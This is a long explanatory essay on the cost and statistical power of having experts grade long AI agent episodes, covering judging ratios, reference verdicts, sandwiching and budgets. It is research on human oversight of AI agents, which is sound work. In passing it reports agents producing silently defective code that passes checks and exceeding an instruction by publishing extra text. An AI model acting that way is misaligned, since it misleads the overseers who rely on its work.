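# The cost and statistical power of having experts grade long AI agent episodes

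## What does an experiment on overseeing long agent episodes measure?

An AI agent is a software system, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that takes a goal from a user, plans its own steps and acts on files, websites or other programs to reach it. People use agents to write code, assemble reports and edit spreadsheets, and some agents finish tasks that take a skilled person hours or days. Someone still has to judge whether the work is right. To study how well people do this, researchers give them finished agent work and measure how often their verdicts are correct.

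Few people can usefully judge a long agent episode, because the judge needs professional skill in the task and enough time to go through what the agent did. Each verdict is therefore slow and expensive to get, so studies collect few of them. How much those few verdicts can establish depends on what the researchers count and what they check it against.

### What the judge receives

An episode is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the finished result. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial". The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a single episode is only one sample of the agent's behavior on that task.

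An episode produces a final artifact that the agent hands over, such as a code change, a report or a spreadsheet. It also produces a trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's messages, actions, tool outputs and intermediate files. Neither is quite the same as what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent's last message announces a booking, but the booking exists only if it is in the airline's database.

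A judge can check the artifact much faster than the trajectory, and sometimes the artifact is enough. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, built a collection of 1,373 items for testing AI models as judges of long computer tasks. People performed the recorded tasks, but the recordings have the form of agent trajectories, with a median of 121 steps. In one recording of 115 steps, the person inserted a pentagon into a logo where the instruction specified a triangle, then did the recoloring and export as requested. A judge could catch this error by comparing the exported logo with the instruction. In another recording, of 195 steps, the person reached the requested goal but also published changelog text that wasn't part of the instruction. A judge who opens only the requested result could easily miss that. Claude Opus 4.7 had the whole recording and still passed it.

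Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers and found that they set limits before the agent started, planned together with it, watched it run, and reviewed the work afterwards. The simplest judging experiment measures only the final review, because the judge gives a verdict on a finished episode and can no longer steer it.

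In such an experiment, the judge is the person who grades the episode. A condition is a way of judging, which the researchers vary. For example, one group of judges might see only the artifact while another also sees the trajectory, or the same judges might work with an AI assistant on some episodes and without it on others. A judgment is one verdict by one judge on one episode under one condition. The experts spend their hours making these judgments.

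### Grading agents and comparing ways of judging

Much expert grading measures how good an agent's work is, with the expert as the measuring instrument. The expert passes or fails each episode, and the share of passes estimates the agent's success rate. In its guide, Anthropic describes human graders as having "gold standard quality" but being slow and expensive, and recommends using them to calibrate cheaper AI graders.

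A study that compares ways of judging might test whether an AI assistant makes judges more accurate. To score the judges, researchers need a reference verdict, the best available answer to whether the episode succeeded. The result is the difference in accuracy between conditions, such as judging with and without the assistant. The agent's success rate is just a property of the episodes being judged.

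In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm reviewed finished runs of a web-browsing agent and judged whether each result was correct. They used the agent's ordinary step-by-step log for half of the tasks and, for the other half, a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. The researchers balanced the order of displays and tasks across participants and recorded their accuracy, time and confidence.

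These measures can lead to different conclusions. When participants wrongly accepted a bad result, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary log and 4.8 with the new display. A researcher who measured only confidence would have concluded that the display worked.

### Sandwiching

The best-known plan for comparisons of this kind comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). She proposed choosing a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. The less capable group then tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgments, using any tools researchers can devise. In her standard example, laypeople try to get reliable medical advice from a language model, and clinicians take part only at the end, when they score the outcome. *Measuring Progress on Scalable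 Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the plan into an experiment with two simplifications. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. On specialized exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model's help. On questions about a long story, under a five-minute limit, they scored 49% and 77%. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses this design. A non-expert tries to get a model to produce a document that matches what the user intended, and an expert evaluates only the finished document.

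The logic of the 2022 experiment depends on who the participants are. Bowman and colleagues hired five people per task and excluded one from each group, because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help and so weren't non-experts in the sense the design requires. The exclusion was defensible, but it also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help, and Bowman and colleagues list it among the limitations.

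### Where the reference verdict comes from when the work takes hours

In the 2022 experiment, four people could each answer 100 questions per condition, and an answer key meant that scoring them took no expert time. An agent's three-hour data analysis has no answer key. The person being tested may need a long time to judge each episode, and someone at least as skilled must then establish whether it succeeded. A study can therefore use expert hours twice on the same episode to get one scored judgment.

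Researchers can avoid some of the cost of expert grading by planting defects, because they then know the right verdict in advance. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent ones, while feeling confident. However, planted defects may not resemble the mistakes that agents make on their own.

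Lù and colleagues got known failures even more cheaply. They recorded people carrying out two closely related instructions, then swapped the instructions so that each recording was paired with a request it didn't fulfill. Reviewers checked all 850 swapped items and kept every one. Successes were harder to certify. Of the 850 recordings paired with their own instructions, which should have been successes, reviewers kept 523 and dropped the other 327 because they couldn't resolve their doubts. I expect this asymmetry to be general, because one violated requirement is enough to establish a failure, whereas a success means that every requirement held.

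Asking experts directly doesn't remove the uncertainty either. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a benchmark for agents that convert neuroscience datasets, the ratings of two human evaluators correlated at 0.607, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Errors in the reference also distort the comparison between conditions. Suppose the reference is wrong on a share $e$ of the episodes, and the judge's own mistakes are independent of those errors. A judge whose true accuracy is $a$ then agrees with the reference at the rate

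$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e).$$

If $e$ is 10%, judges who are right 60% and 75% of the time would score 58% and 70%, so a true gap of 15 points would be measured as 12.

It is generous to assume that the judge and the reference expert make independent errors. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes research tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong, with examples from AI safety research. On such tasks the judge and the expert may make the same plausible error, and the scoring will count it as a correct verdict. The experiment then measures agreement with experts, and whether that is also correctness depends on the task.

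### Twenty episodes, twelve correct verdicts

Suppose a judge grades 20 long episodes without an assistant. Ten episodes succeeded and ten failed, according to reference verdicts that we assume are right. The judge gets 12 verdicts right.

Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, so 12 correct out of 20 is 60%. Judges with the same accuracy can make very different errors. One might get six of ten successes and six of ten failures right, while another might accept nine of the successes but reject only three of the failures. Lù and colleagues saw such differences among their AI judges. On the harder part of their collection, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, given the whole recording at once, accepted 95% of the successes and rejected only 44% of the failures, while GPT-5.5, inspecting the recording with tools, accepted 72% and rejected 90%. They therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the two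 rates. With ten successes and ten failures, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

The 60% describes these 20 episodes. What the researchers want is the judge's true accuracy, the share the judge would get right over all episodes of this sort, and another 20 episodes would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. For a proportion $p$ from $n$ independent verdicts it is

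$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20}} \approx 0.11,$$

or 11 percentage points. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes, 80 in this case.

A 95% confidence interval turns this into a range. If researchers repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The textbook recipe, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 39% to 81% here, but it's unreliable with so few verdicts. Wilson's interval behaves better in small samples:

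$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For 12 out of 20, the center is 58.4% and the half-width is 19.7 points, so the interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%. This result could have come from a judge somewhat less accurate than a coin flip or from one who is right more than three times in four.

Can the researchers at least claim that the judge beats guessing? They need a rule for when to say so, and any rule will sometimes be wrong. The false positive rate is the probability that a study announces a difference when none exists, and researchers conventionally hold it to 5% or less. With 20 episodes, a rule that meets this limit is to announce a difference from guessing only if the judge gets at least 15 or at most 5 right. A judge who flips a coin lands in that region 4.1% of the time. Relaxing the rule to 14 and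 6 would raise the figure to 11.5%. Twelve correct verdicts fall well short either way. (In medicine and machine learning, "false positive rate" also names a property of the judge. For the lenient judge above, who let seven of ten failures through, it would be 70%. That has nothing to do with the 5%.)

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists, and it depends on the size of that difference. A judge whose true accuracy is 75% reaches 15 correct out of 20 in only 62% of studies. In the other 38%, the researchers would report no significant difference from guessing, even though the judge is much better than chance. For a true accuracy of 60%, the power is 13%. Power reaches the usual target of 80% only when the judge's true accuracy is also about 80%.

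Comparing two conditions is harder because chance affects both accuracies. Suppose the same judge grades 20 other episodes with an AI assistant and gets 15 right. The assistant appears to add 15 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{0.110^2 + 0.097^2} \approx 0.146$, and the approximate 95% interval runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 44.

In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants were right 72.9% of the time with the ordinary log and 77.1% with the new display. Twelve people judged four results under each condition, so that is 35 correct verdicts out of 48 against 37 out of 48. They report an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, and say that limited resources left the study without high power. The interval includes both harm to accuracy and a large improvement. The count of 48 also overstates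 the amount of independent evidence, because the verdicts in each condition came from twelve people looking at the same eight tasks.

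## How long does an expert need to judge hours of agent work?

More judgments would narrow the wide intervals of small studies, but every judgment uses expert time. The judging ratio relates that time to the size of the task. It is the time an expert needs to judge the work, divided by the time an expert needs to do it:

$$r = \frac{T_{\text{judge}}}{T_{\text{do}}}$$

If an expert needs eight hours to write a market report and two hours to judge one, the ratio of judging time to writing time is 0.25. This ratio doesn't include the agent's running time, because agents often work far faster than people and a short run can still produce a lot to check.

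### Both times on the same tasks

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to judge the work, a ratio of judging time to working time of about 0.27. These averages cover the 220 tasks in the public subset. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and supplied both the request and a finished deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

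The 109 minutes are the better measurement because software logged the graders' time. The average covers only the first time each grader saw a given task. The 404 minutes come from the task writers' reports, which other professionals in the same occupation checked and corrected. Another summary of the same 220 tasks in the paper gives a mean of 9.49 hours and a median of 5 hours, which doesn't match 404 minutes. Using 9.49 hours as the denominator would make the ratio 0.19.

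A few very long tasks, the longest of which takes 100 hours, cause the gap between that mean and that median. Long tasks also have a large effect on the ratio of total judging time to total working time. Suppose one task takes 1 hour to do and 30 minutes to judge, and another takes 10 hours to do and 2 hours to judge. The two ratios are 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.35, but total judging time divided by total working time is 2.5/11, or 0.23. GDPval's 0.27 is the second kind of figure, because it divides one average by another. It can be used to estimate the total judging hours for a set of tasks with a similar mix of lengths, but it may be far off for any single task.

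GDPval's graders ranked work rather than marking it right or wrong. Each grader saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables, and wrote a justification for the ranking. A model's win rate is how often graders preferred its deliverable to the human professional's. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself in its work.

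For each task, the researchers sampled three deliverables from each model and had three different professionals grade each one. This let them measure both how much a model's work varies and how much graders disagree. It also required nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model across the 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average comparison at over an hour, so grading one model took roughly a working year of expert time.

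Even with all those hours of grading, the experts didn't always agree. The researchers scored each grade as 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, and it averaged 71%. Two graders who picked winners by coin flip would average 50%.

The ratio also determines when an agent saves an expert any time. Suppose the expert reviews the agent's work and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task over. If the agent's work is good enough with probability $w$, the expected expert time is

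$$T_{\text{judge}} + (1-w)\,T_{\text{do}},$$

which is less than $T_{\text{do}}$ only if $w > r$. The estimates in GDPval fit this threshold. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed experts to 0.87 times their normal speed. The model o4-mini, at 29.1%, came out about even at 1.02, and GPT-5, at 39.0%, reached 1.12. All of this assumes that the reviewer recognizes good and bad work correctly, which is the very thing that oversight experiments test.

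### Judging every step or every requirement

In some studies, judges give much more than a verdict. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, compiled 148 agent trajectories with labeled errors to test whether AI models can find them. Most of the trajectories came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, and about 30 came from SWE-Bench, where agents fix bugs in real code repositories. Four annotators with software engineering expertise went through each trajectory step by step. They recorded the location, category, evidence, description and severity of every error, then rated the whole trajectory on four scales.

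Annotation took an average of 30 minutes for a GAIA trajectory and 40 minutes for a SWE-Bench one. Machine learning researchers then verified the labels in four independent rounds of about 20 minutes each, bringing the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. They revised 5.3% of the GAIA steps they checked and 5.6% of the SWE-Bench steps. For planning an oversight experiment, 30 to 40 minutes is the better estimate of the time for one judgment, and 110 to 120 minutes for a careful reference verdict. Neither gives a ratio of judging time to task time, because Deshpande and colleagues didn't time experts doing the tasks.

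In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate published machine learning papers by writing all the code and running the experiments. They graded each attempt against a rubric, a weighted list of pass/fail requirements that they had agreed on with an author of the replicated paper. The 20 rubrics contain 69 to 1,963 requirements each, with a median of 192.

Starace and colleagues report that grading one attempt took experts "tens of hours" in preliminary experiments. When they compared the cost of human and AI graders, they assumed 12 hours of human work per paper. They also split the requirements into parts that they estimated an expert who knew the paper could check in under 15 minutes each. At 15 minutes per requirement, a rubric of median size would take 48 hours. Grading it in 12 hours would leave less than four minutes per requirement, which is plausible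 if a judge who has found the right file can check several requirements at once. Starace and colleagues do not report any logged grading times.

The time needed to do the task is also uncertain. The researchers say a replication takes an expert several days at minimum. They also hired people who had or were pursuing a machine learning doctorate, and on three papers the best attempts reached an average score of 41.4% after 48 hours. Dividing 12 hours of grading by 48 hours of work gives a ratio of 0.25, and 20 hours of grading gives 0.42. The participants hadn't finished at 48 hours, so using the full time to complete the task would lower both ratios. Excluding the time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended would raise them.

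### Repair estimates and time limits

Some published times resemble judging times but measure something else, such as how long it would take to fix the agent's work. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 gives an example. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve the same issues. METR's reviewers looked at 15 of the agent's pull requests, which are proposed code changes, and judged that none could be merged as it was. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes each to make them mergeable, or 26 minutes each for the four that had passed the maintainers' tests.

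The ratio of repair time to working time is 0.54 (42 minutes divided by 1.3 hours), but METR didn't report how long its reviews took, and warned that the repair estimates were rough and subjective. Judging can take much longer than repair, as when a reviewer spends an hour finding a fault that takes five minutes to fix, or much less, as when a reviewer sees at once that the documentation is missing but writing it takes an afternoon.

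A study's time limit can mislead in a similar way. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for making sense of long research runs by AI agents. Fourteen researchers each reviewed one run with the tool and one with an ordinary chat window and document viewer. They had 20 minutes for each review, and the agent runs lasted 84 minutes on average. Dividing the time limit by the average running time gives 0.24. This is close to GDPval's 0.27 only by coincidence, because the two ratios compare different quantities.

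When a study stops every judge after $c$ minutes, it records the smaller of $c$ and the time the judge would have taken. Suppose five judges would need 15, 25, 40, 60 and 110 minutes, an average of 50. With a 20-minute limit, the recorded times are 15, 20, 20, 20 and 20, an average of 19. A researcher who used that average to plan the next study would allow less than half the hours needed for a full review. The limit doesn't change the median if more than half of the judges finish before it, so it helps to record how many ran out of time. Here four of the five did, so the median can't be calculated from the recorded times either.

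In the Atlas study, each run produced an average of 170 items, including papers the agent had found and experiments it had run. An expert with twenty minutes would have about seven seconds for each. Participants also reviewed selectively in their own work. Of the 14, 13 said they skimmed agent output and prioritized what seemed important, and seven said their agents produced more than they could fully review. People who review this way don't need a fixed amount of time, because they use whatever time they have and accept the risk of missing something.

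A time limit still makes sense when researchers want to know which of two ways of judging works better in the same time, as with Bowman and colleagues' five-minute limit on questions about a long story. The result applies to that limit, and an assistant that helps a judge who has five minutes may add little for one who has two hours.

Unfinished reviews can also distort an average. METR's reviewers skipped three of the 18 tasks for lack of time. If reviewers skip the tasks that look slowest to review, the average time for the rest will underestimate the average for all the tasks.

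The table lists the times. Only the first row has a ratio of judging time to working time for which researchers collected both times on the same tasks.

| Work judged | Expert time to do it | Expert time to judge it | Judging ratio | Where the times come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional deliverables, 220 tasks (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 404 min | 109 min | 0.27 | Doing: self-reports that other experts checked. Judging: logged, first grading of each task |
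| Web research trajectories (Deshpande and colleagues) | Not reported | 30 min to annotate, about 110 min with verification | None | Averages the researchers report |
| Bug-fixing trajectories (Deshpande and colleagues) | Not reported | 40 min to annotate, about 120 min with verification | None | Averages the researchers report |
| Replications of research papers (Starace and colleagues) | Several days at minimum; 48 h left attempts unfinished | "Tens of hours", or an assumed 12 h | Roughly 0.25 to 0.4, very uncertain | Doing: timesheets. Judging: recollection of early trials, and an assumption |
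| Code changes, 15 pull requests (METR) | 1.3 h | Not reported | None (0.54 for repair) | Doing: times from an earlier experiment. Repair: reviewers' estimates |
| Research runs of 84 min (Suh and colleagues) | Not reported | Limited to 20 min | None | The study's time limit |

### What takes the judge's time

A judge who meets a task for the first time has to understand the request before the result means anything. Patwardhan and colleagues note that review gets faster as a professional becomes familiar with a task. Their two figures, 109 minutes for a first grading and "over an hour" for the average comparison, would fit that, although the second is too loose to show how much time familiarity saves. If getting to know the task takes $f$ minutes and the judgment itself takes $g$ minutes, then one expert who judges $m$ episodes of the same task needs

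$$f + mg.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 49 of the 109 minutes are familiarization and 60 are judgment. Three experts who judge one episode each need 327 minutes, while one expert who judges all three needs 229. But that expert judges the third episode already knowing where the first two attempts went wrong, and their misunderstandings affect all three verdicts.

Preparation can also take longer than judging. Starace and colleagues spent "many tens of hours" on each rubric and reused it for every attempt at the same paper. If a rubric takes 40 hours to write and each attempt takes 12 hours to grade, a study with one attempt per paper uses 52 expert hours per attempt, while a study with ten uses 16. Reporting only judging time therefore understates expert time per attempt most in studies with few attempts per paper.

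Reading the reference material takes time too. About two thirds of the GDPval tasks come with at least one reference file, and a grader has to know what is in it to tell whether the deliverable used it correctly. Deshpande and colleagues told their annotators to use only the information in the trajectory, and acknowledged that checking outside information would have taken longer. Their annotators could see that an agent had misread a search result if the result was in the trajectory, but could not tell if a web page the agent relied on was wrong.

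Re-running an agent's work can take machine time or expert time. In PaperBench, researchers ran each attempt's code on a fresh machine before grading it. They allowed up to 12 hours, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. The judge then read the log and compared the results with the paper. If judges had to set up the software themselves, this could take an afternoon. Researchers who report judging times should state who ran the code and whether waiting time counts.

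A second deliverable gives the judge more to read, but it also helps them see where to look. In one of METR's examples, the agent added support for a new kind of type definition with a fix of a few lines. The human version was longer because it also handled definitions for which a user had registered special behavior by hand. A reviewer comparing the two can see that the agent missed this case, but with only the agent's version they would have to think of it themselves. In another example, the agent's function returned the input list and the human's returned nothing. The request didn't specify which was right, and the reviewer considered the question only because the two versions differed.

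GDPval's 109 minutes may not apply to an experiment in which the judge sees one finished episode and decides whether it succeeded. That judge reads less but has no second answer to check against. The question also differs, because a grader can find one slide deck better than another without establishing that either contains correct figures.

Explaining and locating errors takes longer than spotting one. METR's reviewers scored each pull request on five kinds of problem, such as missing tests or poor documentation, and all 15 had at least three. A reviewer who only had to decide whether to merge could have stopped at the first serious problem. GDPval's graders had to justify their rankings in writing, and Deshpande and colleagues' annotators had to find every error and say where it was. A judge can often reject a failed episode early, so the average judging time also depends on the share of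 episodes that failed. If researchers time their judges on a weak agent that mostly fails, they will underestimate the hours needed for a strong one.

The ratio of judging time to working time also depends on whose working time is used. The 1.3 hours in METR's study comes from maintainers who knew the code well, and METR expects contractors without that background to need longer. A judge from outside the project has to learn the code before judging a change to it. For the same task, dividing an outsider's judging time by an insider's working time gives a high ratio, and swapping the two people gives a low one.

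### Does the ratio change with task length?

There are two reasons to expect the ratio to fall as tasks get longer. The time a judge needs to become familiar with a task doesn't grow in proportion to the work. People also spend much of a long task searching and trying things they then discard, and a judge who can check the result directly doesn't repeat any of that.

There are also reasons to expect judging time per hour of agent work to rise with the length of the run, particularly when the result can't be checked directly. One researcher interviewed by Suh and colleagues described a single wrong if-statement that invalidated an entire experiment and was caught only because the result looked suspicious to an expert. Another discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of the intended 2,000. A longer run has more places for such mistakes, and later steps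 build on earlier ones. If the judge has to trace them all, judging time could grow faster than the work.

None of the five studies tests this. Patwardhan and colleagues logged judging time for the GDPval tasks, which range from half an hour to 100 hours, but report only the average. They break down win rates by task length, so someone with the grading logs could probably do the same for judging time.

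In TRAIL, the SWE-Bench trajectories averaged about 33 steps and the GAIA trajectories about 8, yet the SWE-Bench trajectories took only a third longer to annotate, or 1.2 minutes per step against 3.6. Annotation time may therefore grow more slowly than trajectory length, but this is weak evidence because the two groups contain different tasks and agents, and their steps aren't comparable. Annotators also marked fewer errors per step in the longer trajectories, about 0.25 against 0.6. The bug-fixing agent may have made fewer mistakes per step, or annotators who had more to read may have missed more. Revision rates in verification were similar for the two groups, which is some evidence against the second explanation, unless the verifiers missed the same errors.

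Suh and colleagues also asked 12 researchers and research engineers how long their agents usually run and how long they need to make sense of the results. The one with the shortest runs, 5 to 30 minutes, reported spending 30 minutes to an hour. The two with runs of up to 19 hours or more both answered "2+ hr". The time needed to understand the results seems to grow more slowly than running time. But these are rough self-reports, "2+ hr" has no upper limit, and an agent's running time isn't the time an expert would need to do the same work. An agent can run for 19 hours because it is training a model, without producing much more to review.

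Comparing across studies doesn't settle it either. GDPval's ratio is 0.27 for tasks of almost seven hours, and PaperBench's ratio for work of 48 hours or more is about the same or higher, depending on which grading time is right. The judges also did different work, since GDPval's ranked deliverables and PaperBench's checked hundreds of requirements.

For a study of long episodes, this gap in the evidence can change the budget by a factor of two. Suppose judging time is a fixed part plus a part proportional to the work:

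$$T_{\text{judge}} = a + b\,T_{\text{do}}.$$

GDPval's averages of 6.7 hours of work and 1.8 hours of judging must then satisfy the same equation, but infinitely many pairs of $a$ and $b$ do. If $a$ is zero, $b$ is 0.27, and a 40-hour task takes 10.8 hours to judge. If $a$ is one hour, $b$ is about 0.12, and the same task takes 5.9 hours. A one-hour task takes 16 minutes to judge in the first case and 67 minutes in the second. Before choosing a number of episodes, researchers can have two or three experts judge a few episodes of very different lengths, with no time limit, and record how long each takes. Even a few such timings would be better evidence about their own tasks than any ratio in the table.

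## What does one graded episode cost, and how many can a budget buy?

Judging hours turn into money once someone has to pay the judges, and the judges aren't the only cost. Researchers also pay to run the agent, to establish the right verdict on each episode, and to find and train the experts:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{total} = {} & \text{episodes} \times (\text{agent run} + \text{reference verdict} \\ & + \text{judgments per episode} \times \text{hours} \times \text{hourly rate}) \\ & + \text{recruitment and training}\end{aligned}$$

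Everything inside the parentheses grows with the number of episodes, while recruitment and training grow with the number of experts. "Judgments per episode" counts verdicts across all conditions. If half of the episodes go to judges with an AI assistant and half to judges without one, each episode gets one judgment, but if every episode goes to both groups, each gets two. The hours per judgment equal the judging ratio times the length of the task.

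### What an expert's hour costs

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues put the average cost of one review at $86. They multiplied each review's time by the median US wage in the occupation, which works out at about $47 an hour for a 109-minute review. On the same basis, doing a task cost $361, or about $54 an hour. They note that these wages probably understate the market cost, because they had recruited unusually experienced people. A median wage also omits any recruiting firm's fee. Even at these wages, the 1,980 comparisons needed to grade one model would cost at least $94,000 at one hour each, and $170,000 at $86 each.

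Experts in AI research cost more. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human researchers at designing machine learning experiments, and valued the researchers' time at $119 an hour. The researchers had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At that rate, GDPval's 109-minute review would cost $216 instead of $86.

Trained annotators without professional expertise can cost far less. *TRACER* (2026), which presents a method for simulating users in conversations, paid its annotators 50 RMB an hour, roughly $7. They had at least an associate degree and about a year's experience labeling data. Such annotators couldn't replace an experienced accountant or engineer, but they could be the less capable group in a sandwiching experiment.

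Some researchers pay graders by the task. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from scientific papers. They paid people who had or were pursuing a PhD £150 to rank three or six attempts at the same figure, with a £125 bonus after the fifth ranking and another after the eighth. The 117 rankings from 20 people cost at least £17,550 before bonuses. The fee comes to £50 per attempt in a ranking of three and £25 in a ranking of six.

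A fixed fee makes the budget predictable, but judges who read less earn more per hour. Falck and colleagues asked participants to justify each ranking, explain what the original figure showed and suggest a correct method for reproducing it, which is hard to do without reading the paper. Their £150 paid for a ranking rather than a pass/fail verdict.

### Cheaper experts may be different experts

Paying less per hour makes a budget cover more hours. METR lowered its hourly pay between two experiments on how much AI tools speed up software developers, but it partly attributes problems in the second experiment to the lower pay.

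In the first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025, METR paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour. They took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR started the second experiment in August 2025, with newer AI tools and a rate of $50 an hour. Ten of its 57 developers had taken part in the first. As before, developers listed the tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

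METR (2026) published the results, from more than 800 tasks, in February. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR called these results "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement, because the people and tasks in the data no longer represented the ones it wanted to study.

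Developers had become harder to recruit and keep, because more of them didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. The missing developers and tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is larger than its estimates.

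METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the lower rate "likely contributed". It can't separate the two effects in its data because the pay, the tools and most of the developers changed at the same time. To measure the effect of pay, METR would have had to randomly vary the rate it offered to the developers it invited.

Something similar could happen in a judging study. Experts who rely on an AI assistant may be the least willing to judge long episodes without one, especially at a low rate. Suppose an assistant adds 20 points to the accuracy of half the available experts and nothing to that of the other half, for a true average of 10 points. If low pay drives away half of the experts the assistant helps, the average among those who remain is 6.7 points. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 buys three times as many hours, but the extra judgments make the estimate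 more precise without moving it closer to 10.

Judges can't hold back episodes if researchers choose which ones they grade, and METR lists fixed tasks as a possible redesign. It also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Judges can still decline the invitation or drop out, so researchers need to record who does, at what pay rate, and in which experimental condition.

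### The agent's run

Running the agent usually costs a small fraction of what a person would charge for the same work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 produced a GDPval deliverable for about 76 cents, or 1/474 of the human cost. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged $24.79 per task on average, while an agent cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (4% of the human price) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (10%). Jaffe and Sherburn's best model cost $282 per run, about 3% of the $9,123 that a human expert's run cost.

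If the agent costs 3% of what an expert would charge and a judgment costs 27%, one judgment costs as much as nine agent runs. The agent's share can be higher when the agent needs expensive hardware or the researchers use the most expensive models. In *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can work for a requested length of time, 666 runs cost about $3,000 with OpenAI's Sol and $12,000 with its Astra, or about $4.50 and $18 per run.

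Researchers also pay for runs that no expert grades. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of computer-use agents, used an automatic filter to discard runs spoiled by network failures, frozen programs or anti-bot blocks before anyone reviewed them. When a run costs a few dollars and a judgment costs hundreds, it makes sense to run the agent extra times and discard the broken runs.

### Finding and training the judges

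GDPval's experts needed at least four years in their occupation, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report what this screening cost. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), each of three experts had a two-hour training session with five practice cases and a calibration round. They then judged 40 cases at an average of 68 minutes each. That is six hours of training in total, compared with at least 45 hours of judging.

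Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of their 24 experts to read up on the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At $119 an hour, this costs $476 to $1,904 per expert. Those experts were preparing to do the tasks, but a judge from a neighboring specialty might need as much reading time to grade them.

Training annotators can cost more than the judging. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), a project on describing videos, new annotators typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. Annotating each aspect of a video took a few minutes, and the annotators covered about 4,000 videos. A study that needs 200 judgments has too little work to justify months of training, so it has to hire people who already have the skill and pay for their earlier training through the hourly rate.

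### What $50,000 buys

Suppose the agent's task would take an expert eight hours, the judging ratio is 0.27, as in GDPval, and experts cost $120 an hour. One judgment takes 2.16 hours and costs

$$8 \times 0.27 \times \$120 \approx \$259.$$

If the whole $50,000 is spent on judgments, it buys 192. In a comparison of two conditions with different episodes in each, that covers 96 episodes per condition with one judge per episode, or 32 with three judges per episode.

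If a judge has to trace the trajectory and needs as long as the task would take, the ratio is 1 and a judgment costs $960. The same budget then buys 52 judgments, enough for 26 episodes per condition with one judge each or eight with three judges each. Doubling either the hourly rate or the ratio halves the number of judgments.

All of these numbers assume that the reference verdicts are free.

### When the reference verdict needs its own experts

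Suppose an episode has no answer key, and three experts must each review it to establish whether it succeeded. If each takes as long as a judge, the reference verdict costs 3 × $259, or $778. A panel of three is reasonable, since the verified labels in TRAIL took three to four times as long as a single annotation.

If each episode gets one judgment, the reference verdict takes three quarters of the cost per episode and the $50,000 buys 48 episodes, or 24 per condition. More generally, with $m$ reference experts and $k$ judgments per episode, all at the same rate and speed, the reference verdicts take a share of

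$$\frac{m}{m+k}.$$

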